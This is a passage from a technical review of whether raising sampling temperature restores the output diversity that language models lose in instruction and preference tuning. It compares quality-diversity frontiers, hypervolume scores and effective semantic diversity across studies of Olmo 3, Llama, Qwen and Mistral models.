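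Answers remain concentrated despite this. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, at T = 1.0 and top-p 0.9. A river appeared in 81% of the newer models' answers, compared with 90% for the original study's models. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the original study's claim that the answers form two clusters, "river" and "weaver", because they found one dominant image and many rare ones.

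That shape would suit temperature, which can make rare images more common but can't help if they are missing altogether. But much of the variety came from five models that tended to answer with a list of metaphors. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, the effective number of images was only 1.9. (This version of the effective number is based on entropy.)

### New wording without new ideas

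An improved embedding score doesn't guarantee that a heated model produces more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues show this by varying prompts instead of temperature. They reworded a request for a metaphor in five ways, on 12 topics, and measured how many independent directions the answers spread over in embedding space. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised the average within a single model from 17 to 29. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by another language model, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

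Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%. An answer that is hard to classify may be original or merely confused, and text sampled at a higher temperature would probably raise the same difficulty.

Peeperkorn and colleagues' stories also support this, since their meaning hardly changed at higher temperatures. So do the Olmo 3 stories, whose wording became more varied during training while their content became more alike. Karouzos and colleagues also measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many dissimilar outputs a set contains. For 16 stories per prompt, the score was 6.9 for the base model and 2.6 for both finished models.

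### How much of the gap can be recovered

The Olmo 3 data come closest to allowing a calculation of how much lost diversity a higher temperature restores, because they include the base model and every later stage on the same prompts. Karouzos and colleagues never raised the sampling temperature of a tuned model, but they did test another change at sampling time, switching off the Think model's written reasoning. On stories, this raised the embedding distance from 0.199 to 0.245, closing only 13% of the gap to the base model's 0.540.

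Their tables show a large exception for summaries of Reddit posts, where the distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, closing 84% of the gap to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, and a judge model preferred them to the reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%. A change at sampling time can therefore nearly match the base model's score, at least when quality is allowed to fall.

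The results also suggest how much diversity a higher temperature would have to restore in a tuned model. Besides the main setting of T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model at T = 1.0 with top-p at 0.7. The table compares the diversity the base model gained from the T = 1.0 setting with the diversity the Instruct line lost in training. The second task consists of questions on contested topics, and the last two are open-ended requests.

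| Embedding distance | Stories | Contested topics (PRISM) | Instructions (Alpaca) | User requests (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, T = 0.6 | 0.540 | 0.408 | 0.319 | 0.335 |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.276 | 0.141 | 0.170 | 0.129 |
| Finished Instruct | 0.202 | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.118 |
| Base model's gain at T = 1.0 | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.077 | 0.015 |
| That gain as a share of the whole gap | 14% | 14% | 37% | 7% |
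| That gain as a share of the loss after SFT | 65% | 86% | 135% | 136% |

If the same rise in temperature increased the finished model's diversity as much as it did the base model's, it would close 7% to 37% of the gap between them. That gain would make up for most or all of the diversity lost after SFT, during DPO and the final round of reinforcement learning. On open-ended tasks, a moderate rise in temperature might therefore offset the drop in diversity score from preference tuning, but not most of the drop from SFT.

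This is only a rough estimate, and it could be too high or too low. The tuned model's probabilities are more concentrated, so the same change in temperature would probably move them less. But the higher-temperature setting also discarded more of the tail, which hides part of the effect of temperature. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, discarding more of the tail outweighed the higher temperature, and the base model became less diverse at T = 1.0. A user could also raise the temperature above 1.0, but would risk the breakdowns described earlier.

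Chat models also normally receive prompts inside markers that separate the user's turn from the reply, while base models usually get plain text. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that removing this structure generally made outputs more diverse on tasks including story completion and open-ended generation. Some of the measured diversity gap between base and chat models may therefore come from the format, and a user could recover that part without changing the temperature.

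It isn't clear that the base model's diversity score on stories is worth matching. A judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. The base stories also scored low for varied wording, which suggests that many of them repeated themselves. Some of their distance from one another may come from text that wandered off the prompt. A heated chat model that matched the base model's 0.540 by wandering just as far would close the measured gap, but its stories would be worse.

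## The quality-diversity frontier before and after preference tuning

To measure the tradeoff between quality and diversity, researchers sample a model at many temperatures and plot both scores for each one. The model's quality-diversity frontier is the set of points where no other temperature does better on one score without doing worse on the other.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) proposed temperature sweeps to compare text generators. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Hugh Zhang et al., 2020) used the approach to compare sampling methods.

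### Why one temperature misleads

Suppose a sweep of a base model and its tuned version gave these made-up scores:

| Diversity | Tuned model's quality | Base model's quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 (at T = 1.0) | 0.73 (at T = 0.4) |
| 0.30 | 0.75 (at T = 1.2) | 0.72 (at T = 0.6) |
| 0.40 | 0.65 (at T = 1.4) | 0.70 (at T = 0.8) |
| 0.50 | 0.40 (at T = 1.6) | 0.60 (at T = 1.0) |

Sampling both models only at T = 1 shows that the base model is more diverse and the tuned model writes better, but not which model is better at a given level of diversity. Here the tuned model is better at a diversity of 0.30, and the base model is better from 0.40 upwards. At T = 1.6, the tuned model is as diverse as the base model at T = 1, but its quality is then 0.40 instead of 0.60.

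If tuning had only sharpened the token probabilities, the base and tuned models would have the same quality-diversity curve but reach each point on it at different temperatures. If the curves differ, tuning has changed which combinations of quality and diversity the model can reach.

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared five base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. Each model wrote 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. Measured against human stories, tuning raised precision but lowered recall (coverage of the human stories). But Verine and colleagues got the same pattern on most tasks by lowering the temperature of a single model. The *Mind the Gap* result is therefore as consistent with a move along one quality-diversity curve as with a shift to a different curve.

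In the study's comparison of training stages, recall fell much more during DPO than during SFT in two generations of OLMo, but SFT caused the larger loss in Olmo 3. It is also unclear how much of either loss a higher temperature could reverse, because no temperature sweep shows this.

### What hypervolume measures

Hypervolume reduces a frontier to one number. The researcher picks a reference point with low quality and low diversity, then draws a rectangle from it to every point that scores higher on both. Hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

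In the example, the reference point has a diversity of 0.20 and a quality of 0.60, the lower of the two models' values at T = 1. The tuned model's point at T = 1.2 gives a rectangle 0.10 wide and 0.15 high, and its point at T = 1.4 gives one 0.20 wide and 0.05 high. Together they cover an area of 0.020. The tuned model's other two points add nothing, because quality at T = 1.6 is below 0.60 and the rectangle at T = 1 has no width. The base model's area is 0.022, all of it from temperatures below 1.

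With this reference point, the comparison is between raising the tuned model's temperature and lowering the base model's. The two hypervolumes are nearly equal, even though the tuned model's output quality is far lower at the base model's ordinary level of diversity. A large hypervolume therefore doesn't mean that raising the temperature has restored that level.

### Translations and summaries from T = 0 to T = 2

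Sumita and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5 models at temperatures from 0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2, without truncation. Each model produced ten outputs for each of 500 inputs in each of two tasks. They scored Japanese-to-English translations with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, and summaries of news articles with BERTScore, which compares a summary's content with that of a reference. They measured lexical diversity as one minus Self-BLEU and semantic diversity as embedding distance.

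Raising the temperature generally increased diversity. Quality stayed fairly stable up to T = 1.0 and fell sharply above it.

The reference point was the one used in the example, the lower of the two models' scores on each axis at T = 1. The hypervolumes, in thousandths, were:

| | Base | Tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, translation, lexical | 11.89 | 15.98 | 43.80 |
| LLaMA 2, summaries, lexical | 2.16 | 9.64 | 25.99 |
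| LLaMA 2, translation, semantic | 7.12 | 7.71 | 17.61 |
| LLaMA 2, summaries, semantic | 2.83 | 3.34 | 10.34 |
| Qwen 2.5, translation, lexical | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.03 |
| Qwen 2.5, summaries, lexical | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5, translation, semantic | 11.99 | 0.00 | 11.53 |
| Qwen 2.5, summaries, semantic | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

The last column is for the paper's proposed method, which joins the lower layers of the tuned model to the upper layers of the base model.

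The LLaMA 2 results favour heating most. At T = 1, the tuned model had better quality and the base model had more diversity, so the tuned model's area comes from temperatures above 1, as in the example. That area was at least as large as the base model's in all four rows. Heating the tuned model therefore worked at least as well here as cooling the base model for producing text that is better than the base model's and more varied than the tuned model's. The tuned model's clearest lead was in the wording of summaries, where its area was 9.64 and the base model's was 2.16. The semantic leads are small and could be chance, since Sumita and colleagues tested the merged models against each original but not the originals against each other.

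For Qwen 2.5, the base model has the larger semantic hypervolume on both tasks. The tuned model's hypervolumes of zero are measured from its own scores at T = 1, because those were worse than the base model's in both quality and semantic diversity. Another temperature would have had to improve both scores at once to add any area, so the zeros don't mean that the tuned model's output never varied.

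The lexical zeros have a similar explanation. The tuned Qwen model had more varied wording but lower quality than the base model. The reference point therefore combined the base model's diversity with the tuned model's quality, and neither model exceeded both values at any temperature tested.

The prompts probably caused the tuned model's low quality. Every model received plain text without the usual chat markers (the chat template), which Sumita and colleagues suggest is why the tuned Qwen model did worse than its base. With the template, its reference point and curve might have been different. LLaMA 2 also ran without its template, so its tuned curve may be too low as well.

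The choice of tasks limits the results further. The researchers also measured diversity on stories and dialogue at T = 1, but they scored quality only on translation and summarisation, where a reference text gives a reasonable standard. A good translation keeps the meaning of the original, so if two translations differ greatly in meaning, one is often wrong. A frontier for stories could have a very different shape.

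The merged models' areas were larger because they reached some combinations of quality and diversity that neither original model reached at the temperatures tested. No tested temperature matched or beat 30 of the 31 merged LLaMA 2 models on both lexical diversity and quality in one task, or any of the 31 in the other. But part of the difference in area comes from the number of points. If a frontier were a straight line, one point in the middle would cover only half the area beneath it, four evenly spaced points would cover 80%, and thirty would cover 97%. The merged LLaMA 2 models provided 31 points. The tuned model had five temperatures above 1, where quality was already falling sharply, so probably only one or two of them contributed to its area.

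### Short requests, conversations and stories

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew frontiers for more open-ended tasks in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. They first compared Llama-3-8B with its Instruct version at default settings, on open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Out of ten answers, the base model gave an average of 8.1 different ones and the tuned model gave 2.6. A reward model scored the base model's answers 1.28 on average and the tuned model's 7.62.

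They then sampled both models at a range of temperatures, which the paper doesn't list. They paired each of 11 diversity measures with two quality measures, reward score and perplexity, for 22 comparisons. Perplexity here measures how improbable a text is under the tuned model, and lower is better. This favours text that resembles the tuned model's own, so the 11 comparisons that use perplexity are biased against the base model.

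Their area score, Coverage, is a simplified hypervolume that ranges from 0 to 1. The quality axis runs from the base model's score at T = 1 to the tuned model's. The diversity axis runs from the tuned model's score at T = 1 to the highest value the measure allows. Points outside these limits don't count.

| | Base, lexical | Base, semantic | Tuned, lexical | Tuned, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
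| Short requests (NoveltyBench) | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.273 | 0.128 |
| Conversations (WildChat) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.253 | 0.077 |
| Continuing a film plot | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.282 | 0.106 |

Raising the tuned model's temperature covered two to three times as much area for lexical diversity as for semantic diversity. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that switches between the base and tuned models from word to word, and on short requests it scored 0.495 for lexical diversity and 0.452 for semantic diversity. Large semantic gains were therefore possible, but temperature didn't produce them. This suggests that the gap isn't simply due to the top of the semantic scale being harder to reach. The researchers also warn that very high temperatures produced long, poor texts that inflated the lexical scores.

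For semantic diversity, the base model's area is slightly larger than the tuned model's on short requests and clearly larger on film plots. The base model's figures look unreliable, so this may not mean that tuning made the frontier worse for content. Its lexical and semantic scores are almost identical on every task, which is unlikely for averages of such different measures. The scores may depend mainly on how the researchers extended each curve to the edges of the scale. In a second pair of models, from OLMo 2, the tuned model's overall area on short requests was about twice the base model's, 0.209 against 0.098.

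Wang and colleagues also pooled the points from all the methods and calculated how much of the combined frontier each one supplied. For diversity of meaning in the film plots, the tuned model at various temperatures supplied 41%, the base model 28% and the switching method 24%. The paper describes the switching method as better than all the baselines on this task, which is true of its area score but not of its share of the frontier. Changing only the temperature of one of the original models therefore gave some of the best trade-offs for long stories.

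### When the quality score misses the damage

A quality-diversity frontier can mislead if its quality score is unreliable, and such scores can overrate text sampled at high temperature. Wang and colleagues adjusted the tuned model and the switching method until their automatic quality scores were nearly equal, at 5.93 and 5.85. Four computer science students then rated the outputs for 20 prompts per dataset on a five-point scale. They gave the tuned model 2.83 and the switching method 4.04 on short requests, and 3.44 and 3.83 on conversations.

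One printed example shows what the automatic score missed. At T = 1.45, the tuned model wrote three versions of an email from a 74-year-old in Corfu inviting a boyfriend in Munich to visit more often. One was fluent throughout, but the other two started well and then became gibberish. People rated the three emails 4.5, 2.8 and 3.5. If other reward models overrate such text as much, published frontiers may make high temperatures look better than they are.

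The raters also found the switching method's answers more diverse, in 79% of comparisons on short requests and 64% on conversations. This isn't a pure measure of diversity, because their instructions were to choose the other set whenever one was too garbled to judge. (Effective semantic diversity builds a similar rule into the score by crediting only adequate outputs.)

### Training that keeps more entropy

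Training a model differently on the same preferences might produce a better quality-diversity frontier than varying its sampling temperature. Slocum and colleagues tested this by training versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct on the same dataset of human preferences. They trained one version with DPO and sampled it at temperatures from 1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. They trained the others with Soft Preference Learning, which builds sequence-level temperature into training, at eight settings from 1 to 11.

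To measure diversity, they sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, computed the embedding distance between responses, and had GPT-4o-mini rate how much the responses disagreed and how much their content differed. They measured quality by the average score from a separate reward model, the likelihood of the responses under the reference model, and the win rate against an older GPT-4 on 500 mostly technical questions. Pairing each diversity measure with each quality measure gave nine frontiers.

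In all nine comparisons, Soft Preference Learning gave more diversity at the same quality than raising the DPO model's temperature did. The preference data therefore allow a better quality-diversity tradeoff than raising the temperature achieves. However, each point on the Soft Preference Learning curve requires training a separate model, while a user can change the temperature at any time.

Part of temperature's disadvantage came from sampling more unlikely tokens. When Slocum and colleagues added top-p, top-k or min-p sampling to the DPO model at raised temperatures, Soft Preference Learning still beat every sampling method on six of the nine frontiers, but at least one form of truncated sampling was competitive on the other three.

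The shape of the curves also depended on the diversity measure. Embedding distance and disagreement kept rising with temperature, but the content rating fell at the highest temperatures because GPT-4o-mini rated many of the poor responses as less varied. On that measure the curve bent back, as raising the temperature further lowered both quality and diversity.

On the hard grade-school maths problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% at DPO's original sampling temperature and by 4% when that temperature was raised slightly. Soft Preference Learning needed 84 attempts to match DPO's 128-attempt result at the original temperature, and 106 to match it at the higher one. The small rise in temperature therefore gave DPO roughly half of the gain that Soft Preference Learning achieved.

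Slocum and colleagues' experiment shows that adjusting temperature does not reach some good combinations of quality and diversity. Because they did not plot a curve for a base model, it does not show whether those combinations would restore the diversity of a base model.

### What the base model adds

Peeperkorn and colleagues propose conformative decoding, which truncates the tuned model's distribution at each step, multiplies the square root of the tuned model's probability for each remaining token by the square root of the base model's, and rescales. Sampling at T = 2 also takes the square root of the tuned model's probabilities, so the two methods would be identical if the base model gave all the tokens equal probability. Raising the temperature moves the tuned model's probabilities towards an even spread, while conformative decoding moves them towards the base model's probabilities.

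A made-up choice between three words shows the difference:

| | Tuned model | Base model | Tuned model at T = 2 | Conformative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 90% | 30% | 68% | 71% |
| "thief" | 5% | 69% | 16% | 26% |
| a word that doesn't fit | 5% | 1% | 16% | 3% |

The tuned model gives "thief" and the unsuitable word the same probability, so they remain equally likely at any temperature. The base model's probabilities contain the information needed to tell them apart.

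Peeperkorn and colleagues found that conformative decoding made stories for the same prompt more varied in four of the five models, all except Llama 3.1, with no loss of precision. The gains were modest. They ran every experiment at T = 1, so the results don't show whether a higher temperature would have done as well.

Wang and colleagues' results are better evidence that the base model makes the difference. Choosing at random whether the base or tuned model writes each word scored 0.409 for meaning on short requests, about three times what the tuned model achieved at any mix of temperatures. When they paired two tuned models instead, the score was 0.006 even with their best switching rule, so including a base model mattered more than how the method switched.

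On the test from *Artificial Hivemind*, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, only 5% of the tuned model's answers had a similarity below 0.6 with top-p sampling, and 8% with min-p. The best rule for switching between models raised the share to 15% at the same average reward as min-p.

### Heating against restoring layers

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) reset some of the middle or later layers of tuned models to their base-model values. (This Zhang wrote neither *Verbalized Sampling* nor *NoveltyBench*.) They tested the unmodified tuned models and the restored versions at T = 1 and T = 1.5, with min-p at 0.1 throughout. Two temperatures are too few to trace a frontier, but they allow a direct comparison between raising the temperature and restoring layers.

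Each model wrote 32 answers to each of 100 prompts for jokes, poems and stories. The table gives the average embedding distance for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B:

| | Tuned, T = 1 | Tuned, T = 1.5 | Restored, T = 1 | Restored, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, jokes | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.332 | 0.406 |
| Llama, poems | 0.144 | 0.170 | 0.240 | 0.280 |
| Llama, stories | 0.274 | 0.314 | 0.366 | 0.406 |
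| Gemma, jokes | 0.208 | 0.278 | 0.294 | 0.331 |
| Gemma, poems | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.171 | 0.244 |
| Gemma, stories | 0.294 | 0.317 | 0.364 | 0.405 |

On jokes, raising the tuned model's sampling temperature gave more than 80% of the gain that restoring layers gave at T = 1. On stories, it gave less than half. On poems, its gain was well below that of restoring layers for Llama and slightly above it for Gemma.

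Raising the temperature this way barely changed a judge model's scores for jokes and raised its scores for poems and stories. Llama's stories, for example, went from 93 to 103 points out of 200. For these models, T = 1 wasn't on the frontier for poems or stories, because T = 1.5 gave both higher quality and more diversity. The scores may have risen partly because the judge's criteria included surprise and creativity. Sumita and colleagues found that their models lost quality quickly above T = 1, but they sampled without truncation and used tasks that left less room for variation.

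Zhang and colleagues also asked 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park, and sampled each model 128 times per question. A judge could match every answer to a list. Raising Llama's temperature from T = 1 to T = 1.5 increased the share of listed answers that appeared at least once from 20% to 33%, while the share of correct responses stayed at about 98%. Restoring layers at T = 1 increased coverage of the list to 46%, with 97% of responses correct. Raising the temperature improved coverage about half as much as restoring layers did for Llama, a third as much for Gemma and a quarter as much for Qwen.

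The paper gives no scores for the base models on these tasks, so we can't tell how much of the original gap either method closed. But raising the temperature alone had not brought out all the available diversity. When the researchers restored Llama's layers and also raised the temperature to 1.5, the model gave 62% of the listed answers, and 95% of its responses were still correct.

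## Counting only the usable outputs

Raising a chat model's temperature until it matches its base model's diversity makes sense only if the base model's extra variety is usable. If much of that variety comes from broken programs and stories that stray from the prompt, raw diversity scores overstate what tuning removed, and raising the temperature has less to restore.

Nonsense can raise automatic measures of diversity. In one experiment in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), models were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for diversity. Texts from separate runs then scored as less similar in meaning because the models repeated nonsensical tokens, different ones in each run.

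### A score that ignores failures

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, make the fullest case that raw scores are misleading. They propose effective semantic diversity, which counts only differences between usable outputs. They apply it mainly to computer programs, because software can check whether a program is usable and whether two programs differ in meaning. A program g is valid, written V(g) = 1, if it runs without error and returns a result on every test input. Otherwise V(g) = 0. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they return identical results on every test input.

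The simplest version of the score is the number of different valid behaviours divided by K, the number of programs sampled. The pairwise version is

D = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ d(g_j, g_k)

where the sum runs over all pairs of outputs. The distance d is 1 if both outputs are valid and differ in meaning, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a varied model and a narrow model each write ten programs. Only two of the varied model's programs run, and they do different things. Eight of the narrow model's programs run, but they do only four different things, with two programs for each.

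| | Varied model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ, if a broken program differs from everything | 100% | 91% |
| Pairs that differ among valid programs only | 100% | 86% |
| Different valid behaviours per program written | 20% | 40% |
| Pairwise effective diversity | 2% | 53% |

The varied model wins on the first two measures and loses on the last two, because it wastes most of its attempts.

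The paper defines d in two ways. The definition above is from its appendix, while the formula in the main text also gives a 1 to any pair of one valid and one broken program, so a model can raise its score by producing broken programs. Ten valid programs that all do the same thing would score 0, but if five of them were broken, the score would be 56%. This probably didn't affect the main coding results, because Shypula and colleagues used the simple count for most of their experiments and needed the pairwise version only to compare valid programs with one another.

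### Tuned models come out ahead

The researchers adapted 108 programming-contest problems into open-ended tasks. Each task describes only the input, such as a list of entries with four real numbers each, and asks for a function that processes it in any way. The models were the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models at two sizes, Meta's chat versions, and the Tulu versions at the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages. Each model wrote 32 programs per task under each of three prompts: one without examples, one with two worked examples, and one with two examples that first describe the program in words. The models also answered 100 writing prompts, and a judge model scored the answers for quality and diversity.

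The paper reports its comparisons as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It counts anything above 0.8 as large.

| Effect of preference tuning | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, compared with base | −2.29 | +1.29 |
| Programs, compared with SFT | −1.86 | +0.77 |
| Writing, compared with base | −4.58 | +1.53 |
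| Writing, compared with SFT | −2.39 | +1.54 |

When only usable outputs are counted, every difference in diversity between the tuned and base models changes sign. If these figures are right, a preference-tuned model already produces more usable variety than its base model, so there is no loss for a higher temperature to restore.

Preference-tuned models find more distinct programs in 32 attempts than SFT models do only because more of their attempts work. Among valid programs alone, they repeated themselves more than SFT models did (−1.31), and this was clearest in models tuned by reinforcement learning (−3.12).

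This complicates another of the paper's conclusions, that preference tuning narrows the form of programs while preserving their content. Among valid programs, the differences in wording and code structure were small and not statistically significant, but content did narrow.

### The score across temperatures

Shypula and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0 to about 1.25 for three Llama 3.1 models: the 8-billion-parameter base model and the Instruct versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The base model had the highest embedding diversity, but very few of its programs were valid. Effective diversity is lower at both temperature extremes, because a model keeps writing the same program when the temperature is very low and writes too many that fail when it is high. Raising the temperature therefore improves effective diversity only up to a point, which depends on how quickly the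 model's programs start to fail.

Two other automatic measures did not capture this. With embeddings from a code model, the base model again looked the most diverse. Similarity ratings by GPT-4o-mini mostly followed temperature and did not seem to reflect quality.

The paper never states the temperature used in its main comparisons. This is a serious gap because a comparison at a single temperature can favour either side, so the effect sizes could be too large or too small.

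### What the individual scores show

The paper also prints the separate writing scores of every model. These are the Llama 3.1 results for the prompt without examples, on scales from 0 to 100:

| | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 17.97 |
| 70B Llama-Instruct | 69.4 | 29.1 | 11.32 |
| 70B Tulu 3, SFT stage | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.83 |
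| 70B Tulu 3, full | 92.0 | 21.2 | 15.95 |
| 8B base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.85 |
| 8B Llama-Instruct | 37.3 | 47.9 | 5.99 |
| 8B Tulu 3, SFT stage | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.76 |
| 8B Tulu 3, full | 90.7 | 24.8 | 18.96 |

At 8 billion parameters, the full Tulu model has nearly twice the base model's effective diversity. At 70 billion, the base model scores higher than the full model because the larger base model writes well enough for its varied outputs to count. With this prompt, SFT raised effective diversity to its highest level at both sizes, and the later training stages lowered it, by almost a third at 70 billion parameters.

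Across all three prompts and both generations of Llama, preference-tuned Tulu models beat their base models in 19 of 21 comparisons. Meta's own chat models did worse than their base models in 10 of 12. This may be due more to the prompts than to Meta's tuning. When the prompt included two examples, the quality score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Instruct fell from 69 to 36, which looks like trouble with the format. Sumita and colleagues' tuned Qwen model also did badly without its chat template.

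The summary statistics comparing SFT with preference tuning don't match the printed scores. The summary reports a very large advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT in writing, with a d of 2.76 and a p-value of 0.008. But the reinforcement learning model scores higher in only four of the nine matched rows, and its average is lower, 18.7 against 19.4. A p-value that small would require it to score higher in at least eight of the nine. For DPO, the summary reports a d of 0.96, but the DPO model scores higher in six of 12 rows, and both models average 16.9.

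The summary's other columns, for quality, wording and diversity before accounting for quality, do match the rows in these comparisons. The most likely explanation is that the researchers calculated effective diversity differently for the summary than for the individual scores. Until they clarify this, the evidence that preference tuning adds usable variety in writing beyond what SFT provides is weak.

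Three smaller tests in the appendix, one each for stories, arguments and brainstorming, gave similar results. Each used ten prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The instruction-tuned models clearly beat the base models in all three. Preference-tuned models had a moderate lead over SFT models for stories and arguments, and a negligible lead or none for brainstorming.

### Whether the base model had a fair chance

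Shypula and colleagues' coding prompts end with "Now please implement the function f", and a base model could reasonably continue with another exercise instead of a program. Some of its invalid output may therefore come from not treating the prompt as an instruction.

Worked examples are the usual remedy, and two of the three prompts had them, but they didn't reliably help with writing. Adding two examples lowered the 70-billion-parameter base model's quality from 56 to 41 and its effective diversity from 18.0 to 10.1. When the examples included written reasoning, effective diversity was 17.8. Since the choice of prompt can nearly halve a base model's effective diversity, a comparison with a tuned model depends heavily on the prompt.

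*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used a task that suits base models better, continuing a story from the words "Once upon a time". It asked their instruction-tuned counterparts for a story with that opening, then labelled the content of each story and calculated the entropy of the labels. The tuned models were substantially less diverse under every prompting method, including methods that asked for several stories at once, so badly chosen prompts don't fully explain the gap. But the entropy doesn't measure story quality, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the base models' extra diversity is usable.

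The two studies also disagree about how model size affects diversity, probably for the same reason. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, larger tuned models were generally less diverse than smaller ones. Shypula and colleagues found more effective diversity in larger models, which also write better.

### Where to set the bar

Code can count as valid without being useful, as with a function that returns its input unchanged. Shypula and colleagues tried a stricter test that required every program to return a list of fewer than 1,000 integers, and the main results held.

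In creative writing, someone has to decide what counts as adequate, and the choice can determine the winner. The Olmo 3 stories show how. Their average embedding distance was 0.54 for the base model and 0.20 for the finished Instruct model. Suppose that all the tuned stories are usable, and that the usable base stories are as different from one another as the rest. Under the pairwise formula, with embedding distance as d, the base model's effective diversity is then 0.54 times the square of its usable share. It draws level when 61% of its stories are usable:

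0.61² × 0.54 ≈ 0.20

Tuning would have removed a good deal of usable variety for a reader who accepts 80% of the base stories, but added some for a stricter reader who accepts 40%. The judge model's strong preference for the tuned stories doesn't show how many base stories are usable, because a story can lose a comparison and still be usable.

A continuous quality score has a similar effect. In one version in their appendix, Shypula and colleagues multiply the judge's diversity score for each pair of texts by both texts' quality scores. Halving the quality of every text cuts effective diversity to a quarter, whereas halving every pair's diversity score only halves it. A measure of useful diversity could weight quality and diversity differently.

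The judge may also favour the tuned models' style. One of the six story criteria in the appendix concerns originality, and the others cover readability, relevance, narrative technique, presentation and plot logic. In West and Potts's poetry contests, preference and originality were almost uncorrelated, so a quality score based on general appeal would have discounted some of the most original poems. Shypula and colleagues also warn that model judges' scores are harder to interpret than program tests, that models may learn to exploit these scores, and that a weaker model may end up grading a stronger one.

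In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain (2025) argues that the apparent trade-off between diversity and quality may come from defining both the same way for every task. Two solutions to an equation should use different methods but reach the same answer, while two stories with the same ending partly repeat each other. On this view, no single score can measure how much diversity a model has lost.

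The base model's diversity, like its entropy, may be the wrong goal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares how similar a model's outputs are to each other with how similar samples from a target distribution are. The outputs can be more or less varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset.

### How much of the loss was errors

Karouzos and colleagues tested the argument in 2026 with the Olmo 3 models on six tasks that have checkable answers. They measured embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. If tuning had merely removed mistakes, the gap between base and tuned models would disappear in the second measurement. Any remaining gap would mean that tuning had also made the correct answers less diverse.

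| Task | Share of the diversity loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Short Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |
| Short Python functions (MBPP) | 38% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Instructions with a checkable format (IFEval) | 83% |

For code, this supports Shypula and colleagues' argument that much of the base model's extra variety consists of failed outputs. But the tuned Think model's correct HumanEval programs were structurally alike, which text embeddings can miss. On the other tasks, most of the loss of diversity remained after the researchers removed the incorrect outputs.

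Of the six tasks, the instruction task is closest to ordinary chatbot use, but it has the weakest test of correctness. An answer passes if it meets the stated constraints, even if it has other faults, so a rambling base-model answer in the right form would count as real diversity. None of the tasks is creative writing, where errors are hardest to define.

### When bad outputs cost little

Effective diversity counts every failure against a model, which is right when a person reads each answer. When the outputs are programs that can be tested automatically, discarding failures takes little effort, so the number of attempts matters more than the failure rate.

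Suppose a tuned model's output is valid 90% of the time but has only five equally likely behaviours. Its base model's output is valid 20% of the time and has 50. The expected number of different valid behaviours is:

| Attempts | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 16.5 |

The tuned model leads until about the 26th attempt and then produces nothing new. Shypula and colleagues' result therefore depends partly on their choice of 32 programs per task, and a larger number could favour the base models.

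Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K math problems, where the base model was right in 56% of single attempts and the Think model in 93%. With 16 attempts, every model had at least one correct answer to 94–97% of the problems, so a perfect checker would nearly eliminate the difference between them. Taking the most common of the 16 answers is a filter that needs no checker. It improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and the Think model's by only 0.4%, because the Think model's answers were nearly all the same. The base model's accuracy was still well below what the Think model achieved with a single attempt.

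A filter also makes a high temperature more attractive, as in Fithian and colleagues' coding tests, but it only removes bad outputs. If the behaviours that tuning made rare are still rare at the higher temperature, the user has to generate many outputs to find them.
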